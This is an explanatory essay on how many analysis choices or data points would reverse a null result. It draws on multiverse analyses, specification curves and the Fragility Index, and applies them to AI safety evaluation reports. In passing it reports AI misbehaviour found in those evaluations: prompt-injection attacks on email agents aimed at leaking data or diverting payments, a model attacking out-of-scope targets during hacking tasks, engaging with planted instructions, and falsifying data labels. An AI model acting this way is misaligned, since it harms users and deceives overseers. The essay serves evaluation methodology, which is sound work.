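# How many analysis choices would reverse a null result: minimum-change checks on statistical claims and AI safety reports

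## Null results in AI safety reports and the choices behind them

Developers, government institutes and outside laboratories test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and abilities. Many of these safety evaluations end in a null result, meaning a reported finding of no effect, no difference, no harmful output, or a score below a threshold of concern. Developers use null results to help decide whether to release a model. Each null result depends on analysis choices, such as which test items to use, how to prompt the system and how to score its answers. A minimum-change check finds the smallest number of those choices that would have to change to reverse the conclusion. Researchers already run such checks on clinical trials and social-science studies, and the same reasoning applies to AI evaluations, with some complications.

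### From 16,600 attack emails to a zero

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains a good example of a null result. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other tasks. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in an email in the hope that the agent will follow them. OpenAI simulated 100 inboxes that each received 500 emails, including 166 attacks that tried to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. OpenAI scored none of the 16,600 attack emails as successful.

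One choice behind that zero was the set of test items, which were attack emails written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. GPT-Red had information about the agent's tools and the policy on when the agent must ask the user for permission. In a second version of the test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email after each failure. These 2,638 attempts also produced no successes, so the null result held under one change of method. Human attackers had some successes, which OpenAI describes as hard to reproduce and dependent on elaborate set-ups or very permissive user instructions, though it acknowledges known vulnerabilities. The human testers worked with calendars and shopping as well as email, so the comparison changes the tasks as well as the attacker.

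The wording of the prompt is another choice that can greatly change the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. When the task description did not mention internet access, Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the institute reworded the description to forbid internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). If a rate below 1% counts as a null result, only the second wording produces one.

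A scaffold is the program around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools and feeds the results back. OpenAI planted a message board with improper instructions where a browsing agent could find it. In the scaffold of Codex, the company's coding tool, Astra engaged with the board in 27% of the runs in which it found it. In the dots scaffold, which came with a stricter policy, Astra never engaged with the board. It did not follow the planted instructions in either scaffold. The choice of scaffold therefore changes whether the test gives a null result for engaging with the board, but not for following its instructions.

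A null result can also depend on the number of runs. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo's comparison figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol came from 100 runs. At Astra's rate, if runs are independent, 100 runs would have shown no falsification about 84% of the time, and testers could truthfully have reported that they observed none.

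A scorer decides what counts as a success. It may be a fixed rule, a person, or a judge, meaning a language model that labels another model's outputs. In two other tests of dots, automated scoring flagged one sample as a violation, and staff who read it ruled it a false positive. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checked whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Their judge flagged some runs, the team read a subset of those, and every run they read was a false alarm. The human readers were probably right, but rereading only the flagged samples can lower a count and never raise it. Someone also has to read samples that the judge passed to find what it missed.

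The threshold for harm may affect the result more than the scorer does. When OpenAI gave dots a chain of related tasks whose permissions shifted along the way, it saw no severe breach, but it did see moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. The violation rate with ten tasks in between is therefore either zero or about one in five, depending on whether moderate violations count.

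After scoring, researchers still have to choose which runs to count and which statistic to report. The email result covers 100 "valid" rollouts, but OpenAI's account of the test does not explain what made a rollout invalid. The choice of statistic can change the result in Petri, the tool Souly and colleagues used, because a single run can have several branches. In Petri, one language model plays the user and the surroundings for the model under test, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. If a behaviour appears in the first two of three branches but not the last, the run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if any branch counts and 0.67 if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues measured all three separately.

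A specification consists of one option for each analysis choice, and a report's baseline is the specification it used. A flip is a change of specification after which the reported conclusion no longer holds.

### Zero harms, no difference, below a limit

The email result is the simplest kind of null result, zero observed harms. How much it establishes depends on the uncertainty around the zero, which can be expressed as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If a model gives 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts, the observed rate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. If it gives no harmful answers, the upper end of the interval is still above zero, at roughly three divided by the number of independent trials.

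For the dots test, this gives an upper limit on the true success rate of about 1 in 5,500 emails, or an upper limit of 3 in 100 inboxes that could suffer a successful attack. The first figure sounds far safer, but with 166 attacks per inbox, the two amount to the same risk. The first also requires that emails to the same agent be independent of each other. Neither limit covers attacks unlike GPT-Red's. OpenAI gave a similar warning about another of its zero results, from a test of whether Astra would attack planted infrastructure. It said the result does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

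A difference between two systems, or two groups of people, is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. By convention, that means a probability (the p value) below 0.05. Suppose one model gives 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts and a second gives 18. The rates are 5% and 9%, the p value is about 0.12, and the difference is not significant. With 2,000 prompts per model and the same two rates, the p value drops below 0.00001, even though the models are the same.

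Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a null result of this kind from a randomised trial. They gave 77 laboratory novices access to language models and the internet, gave 76 others the internet alone, and asked both groups to complete laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. Four people in the language-model group finished the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (p = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in success or a doubling. Because so few people finished, the team estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

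Changing a single analysis choice makes one of the trial's secondary null results significant. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which is not significant (p = 0.059). Among participants who kept to the full schedule, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is significant (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had chosen the full set of participants for their primary analysis, and they reported both results. Restricting the analysis to the same subset did not reverse the main result.

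An equivalence test can show that any difference is small, which is a stronger claim than failing to find one. The analyst fixes a margin in advance, say two percentage points either way, and claims equivalence only if the interval around the difference (by convention a 90% interval) lies wholly within it. The two models with 10 and 18 harmful answers fail this test because their difference is 4 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 8.2. Their difference is neither statistically significant nor shown to be small, and the same is probably true of a good many reported nulls. Two models with 100 and 110 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts each would pass, with a difference of half a point and an interval from about −0.7 to 1.7.

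The same logic applies, on one side only, to a score that is supposed to lie below a limit. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for "Critical" biological capability, the top tier in its risk framework. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on one prediction test and 0.528 against 0.600 on another. To show that the true score is below the threshold, the whole interval has to be below it. OpenAI's comparison table lists only single scores, so a reader cannot tell whether a gap of 0.07 is large enough. On two of the four tests, however, OpenAI listed whichever result came closest to the threshold, which was from a "helpful-only" version of the model, and this choice makes the null result harder to overturn.

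### Forking paths, and who gains from a null

Researchers call this freedom of choice analyst degrees of freedom. In the classic demonstration, *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated studies of effects that did not exist and let the analyst pick between outcome measures, add participants after looking at the results, adjust for a further variable, and drop an experimental condition. Together, these four ordinary choices raised the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to about 61%. Gelman and Loken added in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the problem can arise without cheating, even when the analyst runs only one analysis. If the analyst would have made other reasonable choices had the data looked different, the p value is weaker evidence than it appears.

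Null results also depend on the analyst's choices. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave 70 research teams the same brain-imaging data and nine hypotheses to test. On five of the nine, 20% to 40% of the teams reported a positive result and the rest reported a null result.

Researchers in this field mostly worry about false positives, because journals and careers reward discoveries. A developer with a finished model has nearly the opposite incentive, because a null result clears the way to release and a discovery may delay it. The choices that lead to a null result also look innocent, such as using fewer prompts, making one attempt where an attacker would make fifteen, or setting a higher bar for what counts as harm. A small or sloppy test makes it easier to report "no significant difference", but hinders a scientist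 looking for an effect. In its report, OpenAI described lower safety scores for its GPT-6 Sol model on extremism, and for GPT-6 Luna on self-harm among under-18s, as not statistically significant. That may well be correct, but it does not show that the models are as safe as their predecessors on those topics.

The incentive is a reason to check, but it proves nothing by itself. The same report includes the 60 out-of-bounds runs that AISI counted and places Astra in OpenAI's highest tier for hacking ability. Preregistration and blinding don't eliminate analysis choices. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and kept the analysts blind to who was in which group. They still replaced the planned statistical test, because too few people had succeeded for it to be valid, and cut the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value. They made both changes before they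 knew which group had done better, and disclosed them.

### How few choices would have to change?

Any evaluation involves choices that could have been made differently, so learning that some other specification gives a different result is not very informative. It is more useful to know the smallest number of choices that must change, starting from the published specification, to contradict its result. The share of analyses that agree doesn't measure this, because it describes the whole set of specifications and treats the published one as just another member.

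Most analyses can agree on a result that changing one choice could reverse. Poldrack fitted 48 models to measurements of 333 penguins to see whether longer bills are also deeper. Most models gave a significantly positive answer, but some gave a significantly negative one, and all of those left out the penguins' species. Dropping species from the model can therefore be enough to reverse the sign. Here the negative answer is the misleading one, because it mixes differences between species with the pattern within each. Needing few changes to reverse a conclusion shows that it depends on those choices, but somebody still has to judge which options are right. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives figures on both agreement and sensitivity to individual choices for a group of published empirical papers. In one paper, all 216 specifications had the published sign, but only 30% were also significant.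 Across the eight papers with any surviving specification, the most decisive choice changed the share of analyses that upheld the finding by between 15 and 93 percentage points.

As of December 2026, no published AI evaluation report appears to state how few analysis choices would reverse its null result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how scaffolds alter measured safety, comes nearest. Its main analysis covers 18 specifications, built from three options for which benchmarks to include, three for which models to include, and two for how to treat answers that the scoring program could not read. The study reports how many specifications gave a significant result, but not how few changes would reverse a null one. It also records a correction in which changing one choice reversed several null results. The first version of the analysis used a formula for uncertainty that ignored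 the grouping of results by test case. Fixing that formula alone moved 13 of 54 comparisons from not significant to significant, and 11 of those showed a scaffold making the models less safe.

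## The fertility and hurricane studies: running every defensible analysis

Social scientists ran into the problem of hidden analysis choices before AI developers did. Their most thorough response is the multiverse analysis, in which the analyst runs every defensible specification and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Increasing Transparency* and demonstrated it on a study of fertility, religion and politics.

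### Fertility, religion and votes

In 2013 Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that women's religious and political views shift with the menstrual cycle. They surveyed 275 women and then another 502. Among single women, those at a fertile point in the cycle were less religious than the rest, and in the second survey they also leaned more towards Barack Obama over Mitt Romney. Women in relationships showed the opposite pattern. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of fertility depends on relationship status. The team reported five such interactions, all with p values of 0.012 or less, and one null result, on attitudes to fiscal policy.

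The analysis required sorting the women into fertile and not fertile, and into single and not single. Steegen and colleagues listed five options for which cycle days count as fertile and three for estimating when the next period would start. A woman who answered that she was dating or involved with only one partner could count as single, count as being in a relationship, or be dropped from the analysis. They also listed three options for excluding women with irregular cycles and two for excluding women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, they took the alternatives from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, who would therefore find it hard to call them unreasonable.

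The options for the second survey combine into 270 specifications. Sixty are inconsistent, for example because they screen women on their reported cycle length but use a different, calculated length to date the next period, which leaves 210. The first survey has only 120 because it lacked a question that one of the options needs.

In the first survey, only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant interaction for religiosity, and the published analysis was one of the 7. Steegen and colleagues judged the effect too fragile to take seriously. In the second survey, the four published interactions were significant in roughly half of the specifications. Steegen and colleagues advised reserving judgement on these unless someone could argue for particular options.

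For the second survey, Steegen and colleagues printed the p value of every specification behind the four results, so readers can count how many choices separate the published analysis from the nearest one that contradicts it. The published analysis has ten neighbours, meaning consistent specifications that differ from it in exactly one choice.

| Published interaction | Share of 210 specifications significant | Neighbours (of 10) that are not significant | Changes that remove significance |
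|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 42% | 1 | Different definition of fertile days (p = 0.08) |
| Social attitudes | 49% | 1 | Women with one partner count as in a relationship (p = 0.18) |
| Voting | 46% | 2 | Exclude women unsure of their dates, or use their own estimate of the next period (p = 0.11 for each) |
| Donations | 57% | 2 | The same two changes (p = 0.07 and 0.08) |

Each of the four conclusions flips under at least one single change, if a flip means that the p value rises above 0.05. Most single changes don't flip them, though, and the conclusions with a higher share of significant specifications aren't always harder to flip. The religiosity result has the lowest share and stays significant after nine of its ten single changes, while the donation result has the highest share and stays significant after eight.

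A single change must also be enough to remove the effect in the first survey, although the paper has no such grid for it. Nine specifications differ from the published analysis by one choice. Only six other specifications in the whole set were significant, so at least three of the nine remove the effect.

The null result on fiscal attitudes became significant in about 8% of the 210 specifications. Steegen and colleagues published only a histogram of the p values, so a reader can't tell whether reversing the result required changing one analysis choice or several.

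Steegen and colleagues took the spread of results as a sign of weak theory or poor measurement. A clearer survey question about relationship status would have removed one analysis choice and cut the two sets to 40 and 70 specifications, while preregistration would not have reduced either set.

### Hurricanes and the specification curve

A year after the fertility study, Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find those storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal printed four critical letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) used this dispute to introduce a way of plotting and testing a whole multiverse of analyses. The same three researchers had run the false-positive simulations of 2011, and they published a revised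 version of the paper as *Specification curve analysis* in 2020.

The analyst begins by listing the choices, and keeps only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. For the hurricanes, the choices were which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, which regression model to use, what form the predicted effect should take, and what else to control for. Jung and colleagues had dropped the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), after running the analysis with both included. Simonsohn and colleagues also tried keeping both, dropping only Katrina, and dropping up to three more storms that did extreme damage. They measured femininity either as a rating from 1 to 11 or as male versus female. In total they had 1,728 specifications.

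The next step is to run all 1,728 analyses and plot the estimates in order of size, marking under each one the options that produced it. This plot is called the specification curve. The estimated effect of a feminine hurricane name ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more. Of the estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction, but only 37 (about 2%) were statistically significant.

All 1,728 specifications use much the same storms, so their results rise and fall together. This makes it unsafe to treat 1,704 out of 1,728 as overwhelming support, or 37 out of 1,728 as a decisive refutation. The third step, a joint test, accounts for this by checking what curves look like when there is no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any real link between name and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times and ran all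 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 data sets, so the p value is 425/500, or 0.85.

They computed two other summaries of the curve in the same way, and applied the method to two findings from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. That experiment sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names or other names. These are the results in the 2015 version:

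| Finding | Median estimate | Specifications in the predicted direction | In that direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

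In the middle column, all 90 specifications agree on the direction, but this is only weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.125), because shuffled data also quite often give 90 estimates with the same sign. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that the finding on callbacks is robust, the one on résumé quality is weak, and the one on hurricanes is not robust at all.

Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is only roughly true here because all the names before 1979 were of one gender. When the variable was not randomly assigned, the analyst can instead remove the estimated effect from the data and repeatedly sample from what remains. With either method, a high joint p value, like any other non-significant result, does not show that the effect is small.

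Simonsohn and colleagues also found that, even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing virtually any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant. This result does not depend on the share of analyses that were significant or on the joint test, so a reader could conclude that the finding was fragile without taking sides on what the letters disputed. Across all the analyses they ran, the effect was non-significant in nearly 1,700 and significant in 37.

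### A hundred papers, at least five analysts each

A multiverse contains only the options that its author thought of. Several researchers can get around this limit by analysing the same data independently, as Poldrack's 70 brain-imaging teams did. Most many-analyst studies examined a single contentious question, so they don't show whether the results of ordinary papers are as sensitive to analysis choices.

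*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*, used a stratified random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. For one claim in each study, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data as they thought best. In total, 457 people did 504 reanalyses. The project compared effect sizes in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

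Of the 396 reanalyses with a comparable effect size, 34% came within 0.05 of the original and 57% within 0.20. The reanalyses tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Conclusions matched more often than effect sizes did. Of all 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. In 34 of the 100 studies, every reanalyst backed the original claim, and in 80, more than half did.

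Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not land closer to the original results. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in research practice, draws a similar lesson from a project in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. In the *Nature* study, larger samples did not bring reanalyses closer to the original results either. Reanalyses of experiments did agree more often, with 44% coming within 0.05 of the original result, compared with 28% for observational data. That is mildly encouraging for AI evaluations, which are mostly experiments, although their analysts face many choices that psychologists don't.

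The study is less informative about null results than it looks. The project selected claims whose original papers reported evidence of an effect, so its 26% of differing conclusions is a failure rate for positive findings. The sample provides no comparable figure for null results. Each analyst also built an analysis from scratch, so a reanalysis that disagrees with the original may differ from it in one choice or many.

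### Which analyses belong in the set

All of these methods need someone to decide which specifications are defensible. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers have been far too relaxed about this. A multiverse makes sense if the options are interchangeable. If one option is better than the others, the rest only add noise, which grows quickly with the number of choices. Suppose an analyst treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when each has a right answer. Only one of the 32 resulting specifications, or 3%, is fully justified. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4%. A real effect could appear in the one fully justified analysis and disappear in a summary of all of them.

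They describe several ways options can fail to be equivalent. One measure may be more accurate than another, or one analysis may have more power to detect an effect. Two analyses may also estimate different things, which often happens when they control for different variables, as the penguin models with and without species did.

Their example of poor measurement is a study by Orben and Przybylski of digital technology and adolescents' well-being. One of its questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80% of the variation in scores is signal. The multiverse also included more than 15,000 shortened measures, each a single item or a combination of a few. A single item has an expected reliability of about 0.14. Noise in a measure shrinks the correlations found with it. By the standard formula, a correlation measured with one of those items would be about two fifths as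 large as with the full questionnaire. Including many such measures can therefore make a null result look robust.

Orben and Przybylski concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues ran their own specification curve on the same data with different choices and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman use that dispute to argue that the answer depends on what a multiverse is for. Gelman co-wrote the fertility reanalysis. To criticise a study, a multiverse should contain the analyses the researchers might realistically have run, including some that answer slightly different questions, because researchers do switch between questions without noticing. The fertility multiverse was of this kind, and its reliance on Durante's own earlier papers was a strength.

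A researcher can also use a multiverse to persuade. Rohrer had done so in an earlier study of birth order and personality, where the vast majority of specifications gave a null result for almost all of the traits. This works if readers accept the list of specifications, but those who reject it can dispute hundreds of analyses. The third purpose is to settle what is true. For this use, Rohrer and colleagues largely share the worry that a multiverse can mix analyses that answer different questions. They cite Auspurg's criticism of a large political science multiverse. Once she specified the exact quantity to estimate, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation in the results.

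They reply to Del Giudice and Gangestad mainly on practical grounds. Sorting options into equivalent and non-equivalent takes the same subject knowledge that is in dispute, and in many cases nobody has it. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method by Short and colleagues (2026), likewise describes analysis choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. Without preregistration, a researcher could also declare options non-equivalent because they give unwelcome results. Del Giudice and Gangestad do allow for uncertain cases, and recommend treating a multiverse of such options as exploratory. In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), Hullman sees no reason why researchers should agree more easily on a whole set of analyses than on one. She expects the question to become more pressing now that AI agents can easily build a multiverse from a published paper.

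The objection seems right, and it applies most strongly to percentages. The hurricane curve includes some specifications that test whether feminine names are deadlier overall and others that test whether they are deadlier in more destructive storms. Someone who rejects half of these can fairly ignore the 2% figure. Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating such shares as probabilities, because the specifications overlap and are not equally likely to be correct. The finding that almost any single change removes the effect holds up better, since a critic needs only one clearly legitimate change. But the minimum number of changes needed to reverse a result can also mislead, because adding options to the list can never increase it, and one bad option may be enough to reduce it to one.

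### Two studies with the same curve

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of information. Two laboratories each test whether a new chatbot gives more harmful answers than its predecessor. Both identify the same three analysis choices, with two options each, and their p values happen to match for every specification. Laboratory A publishes the analysis with hard prompts, ten attempts per prompt and a narrow definition of harm. Laboratory B publishes the one with ordinary prompts, one attempt per prompt and the same definition.

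| Prompts | Attempts | Definition of harm | p value | Changes from A's baseline | Changes from B's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One | Narrow | 0.43 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary | One | Broad | 0.38 | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Ten | Narrow | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Ten | Broad | 0.24 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | One | Narrow | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | One | Broad | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | Ten | Narrow | 0.41 | 0 | 2 |
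| Hard | Ten | Broad | 0.01 | 1 | 3 |

Both laboratories report no significant difference, with almost the same p value. Their specification curves are identical, with seven of the eight specifications agreeing with the published conclusion. A joint test would not separate them, because it doesn't depend on which specification was published. But A would find a significant difference if it broadened its definition of harm, while B would have to change all three of its analysis choices. The minimum change count, the smallest number of changes that reverses the result, is therefore one for A and three for B.

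A reader could work this out from the curve if the laboratories marked their baselines on it, at least with eight specifications rather than 1,728. B's null result takes more changes to reverse because B chose the option less likely to reveal harm every time, so the higher count does not make B's the better study. A tested the chatbot harder, yet its null result looks fragile.

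## Clinical trials and chatbot rankings: how many data points must change

Medical researchers also count the changes needed to reverse a result, but they keep the analysis fixed and change the data. One advantage of their count is that patients are equal units, unlike analysis choices. Statisticians disagree about whether the count adds any information beyond the p value, and much of their argument also applies to the minimum change count.

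### The Fragility Index

Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues proposed the Fragility Index in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (2014). It applies to trials that divide patients into two equal groups, record whether each patient had some event, such as a heart attack, and find a significant difference between the groups. The analyst changes one patient's outcome from no event to an event in the group with fewer events, recalculates the p value with Fisher's exact test, and repeats this until the p value reaches 0.05. The index is the number of patients whose outcomes were changed.

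Walsh and colleagues compare two invented trials. In the first, 1 of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, against 9 of 100 on a placebo (p = 0.02). One more heart attack in the drug group raises the p value to 0.06, so the index is 1. In the second trial, the counts are 200 and 250 out of 4,000 each (p = 0.02 again), and nine more heart attacks in the drug group are needed to bring the p value above 0.05.

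The team then calculated the index for 399 trials with significant results, published in five leading medical journals between 2004 and 2010. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. They also cite a trial of intravenous magnesium for suspected heart attacks, which enrolled 2,316 patients and reported 24% fewer deaths (p = 0.04). Its index was 1, and a later trial of more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

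Forty of the 399 trials had an index of zero, meaning they lost significance when Walsh and colleagues replaced the original analysis with Fisher's exact test, without changing any patient's outcome. One analysis choice was enough to reverse these results. Most of the 40 had originally used methods that account for when each event happened, which Fisher's test ignores, so the original analysis may well have been better.

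### The reverse index for null trials

Khan, Fonarow and colleagues (2020) reversed the procedure for null results in *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial Results*. The analyst removes events from the group with fewer, one patient at a time, until the p value falls below 0.05.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients in one group have an event, and 20 of 100 in the other. Fisher's exact test holds the totals fixed, at 30 events and two groups of 100, and gives the probability that chance alone would split the events at least this unevenly. The probability that exactly k of the 30 events fall in the first group is

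C(100, k) × C(100, 30 − k) / C(200, 30),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up this probability for every k from 0 to 10 and from 20 to 30 gives p = 0.073, a null result. If one of the ten patients in the first group had not had the event, the split would be 9 against 20 and the p value 0.043. The reverse index is therefore 1. If the first group had started with 15 events, the p value would have been about 0.46 and the index 6, because the group would still have to come down to 9.

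Changing one patient's outcome would reverse this null result, and so would using a common alternative test. A chi-squared test without its continuity correction gives p = 0.048 for the original 10 and 20, which an analyst would have reported as a significant difference.

Khan and colleagues examined 167 null trials from three leading journals and found a median reverse index of 8, the same as Walsh and colleagues had found for significant results. About a third of the null trials had an index of 5 or less. Khan and colleagues separately discuss a heart-disease trial, with a reverse index of 5, that found no significant benefit from surgery after five years but a significant benefit after ten. The counts are lower in orthopaedic surgery, where *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 fragility studies, reports a typical index of 3 for significant results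 and 5 for null ones.

Khan's rule always widens the observed gap, which can be the wrong direction for a safety test. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 novices with language models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without. Under Fisher's exact test, the difference becomes significant if all four successful novices with language models fail instead, so the reverse index is 4. But that would be evidence that the models hinder novices. Evidence that they help would require ten more successes in the language-model group. Anyone reporting such a count for a safety test should therefore specify which conclusion would replace the null result.

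### How much the count adds to the p value

The main criticism of the Fragility Index is that it largely restates the p value and the sample size. The analyst computes it from the same four numbers as the p value, the two group sizes and the two event counts, so it can't add any new information about the trial. Walsh and colleagues found that the median index rose from 3 among trials with p values between 0.01 and 0.05 to 26 among those below 0.001, and from 4 in the smallest quarter of trials to 14 in the largest. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* reports a correlation of −0.857 between the index and the p value across 66 trials, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In null trials, the reverse index tends to be higher when the p value is further above 0.05. Khan and colleagues found a median reverse index of 3 for p values between 0.06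 and 0.10, and 12 for those above 0.5.

*Dismantling the Fragility Index* (Potter, 2020) argues that the index is also misleading. Potter calculated the probability that a treatment works, given the data, and concluded that the index unfairly penalizes small trials for reaching the same significance level with fewer events. In the two invented heart-attack trials, for example, chance alone typically shifts the gap between the groups by about 3 heart attacks in the small trial and about 21 in the large one. The observed gaps are 8 and 50, both roughly two and a half times the typical shift. The small trial has a lower index mainly because changing one patient's outcome closes a larger share of its gap. Potter recommends replacing the index with sensitivity analyses, which vary the assumptions behind a result.

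Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), who defend the index in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, agree that it rests on largely the same idea as the p value. But they argue that a number of people is easier to understand than a probability. They also argue that requiring an index well above zero is a stricter test than p < 0.05, which they consider necessary because later studies so often reverse medical findings. The second argument is a weak defence of the index, since lowering the p value threshold would also make the test stricter.

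The first argument is better, especially when the reader can compare the index with another number of people. Walsh and colleagues found that the number of patients a trial had lost contact with exceeded the index in 53% of the trials that clearly reported that number. For the null trials the figure was 41%. The missing patients would have to differ from the rest in just the right way to reverse the result, but the comparison still gives a reader some idea of the risk, which a p value alone does not.

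In an AI evaluation, the number of changes needed can similarly be compared with the judge's labelling errors. The two models in the earlier example gave 10 and 18 harmful answers to 200 prompts each. That difference becomes significant under Fisher's exact test if three of the first model's ten harmful labels are wrong. Someone who knows how often the judge mislabels harmless answers as harmful can decide whether three such errors are plausible.

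Alexander and colleagues instead criticize the index because the patients whose outcomes it changes are unusual. In their example, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated patients have an event (p = 0.49). Changing seven outcomes makes the difference significant, but all seven must come from the 15 untreated patients who had an event, about 2% of the participants. They propose a stochastic fragility index, the smallest k for which more than half of all possible sets of k participants could reverse the result if some or all of the set had different outcomes. For this trial it is about 18 instead of 7. Similarly, one combination of changes to the analysis choices may reverse a conclusion even when most combinations of the same size would not.

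### Dropping the most influential observations

The Fragility Index needs a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, which rules out most regressions. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a more general check that drops observations instead of changing them. It tests whether removing a small share of the data, often under 1%, would reverse the conclusion. Trying every possible set is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to drop 4 observations out of 400, which would take over 33 years to test at one second per analysis.

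Their method, called approximate maximum influence perturbation, avoids most of this work:

1. The analyst gives each observation a weight of 1. Setting a weight to 0 drops the observation, and a value in between counts it partially.
2. The analyst calculates an influence score for each observation, ψₙ = ∂φ/∂wₙ. Here φ is the result of interest and wₙ is the weight of observation n, so the score is the rate at which the result changes as the weight changes. This requires only one run of the original analysis, plus some quick calculations.
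3. Dropping an observation lowers its weight by 1, so it changes the result by about −ψₙ. Adding these changes together gives an estimate of the effect of dropping a whole set.
4. The analyst sorts the observations by score and picks those whose removal should push the result furthest in the chosen direction, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
5. The analyst drops that set, which the method treats as the most influential one, and runs the original analysis again on what remains.

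The result φ can be the estimate or one end of its confidence interval. An analyst can therefore try to reverse a null result by looking for observations whose removal would move the whole interval above or below zero.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small business loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The published result was null. The estimated effect of access to loans on household business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for local prices, with a standard error of 5.88. Using the influence scores, the team predicted that dropping one household would raise the estimate by 4.95. When they removed it and reran the regression, the estimate rose to +0.4. The standard error fell to 3.19, so that household accounted for about 70% of the variance of the estimate.

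A change of sign means little when the original estimate was so uncertain. Dropping 15 households, about 0.09% of the sample, is more informative because it produced a significant gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55. Broderick and colleagues advise readers to treat a sensitive result as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, but they don't conclude that the loans worked. The other economics studies they examined varied a lot in sensitivity, and some results survived removing 5% or even 10% of the data.

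Dropping 1% of the data can reverse a conclusion even when the sample is large. The standard error shrinks as the number of observations N grows, but the effect of dropping the worst 1% does not, because 1% of a larger sample is more observations. Broderick and colleagues show that a conclusion fails the check when the ratio Δ/σ is too small, where Δ is the change in φ that would reverse the conclusion and σ is roughly the standard error multiplied by √N. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, dropping the worst 1% moves the estimate by about 0.027σ. With 1,000 observations, that is less than one standard error. With 16,500, it is about 3.4 standard errors, more than enough to overturn a barely significant result. Measuring fragility as a share of the data therefore makes large studies of small effects look fragile, while counting patients does the same to small trials.

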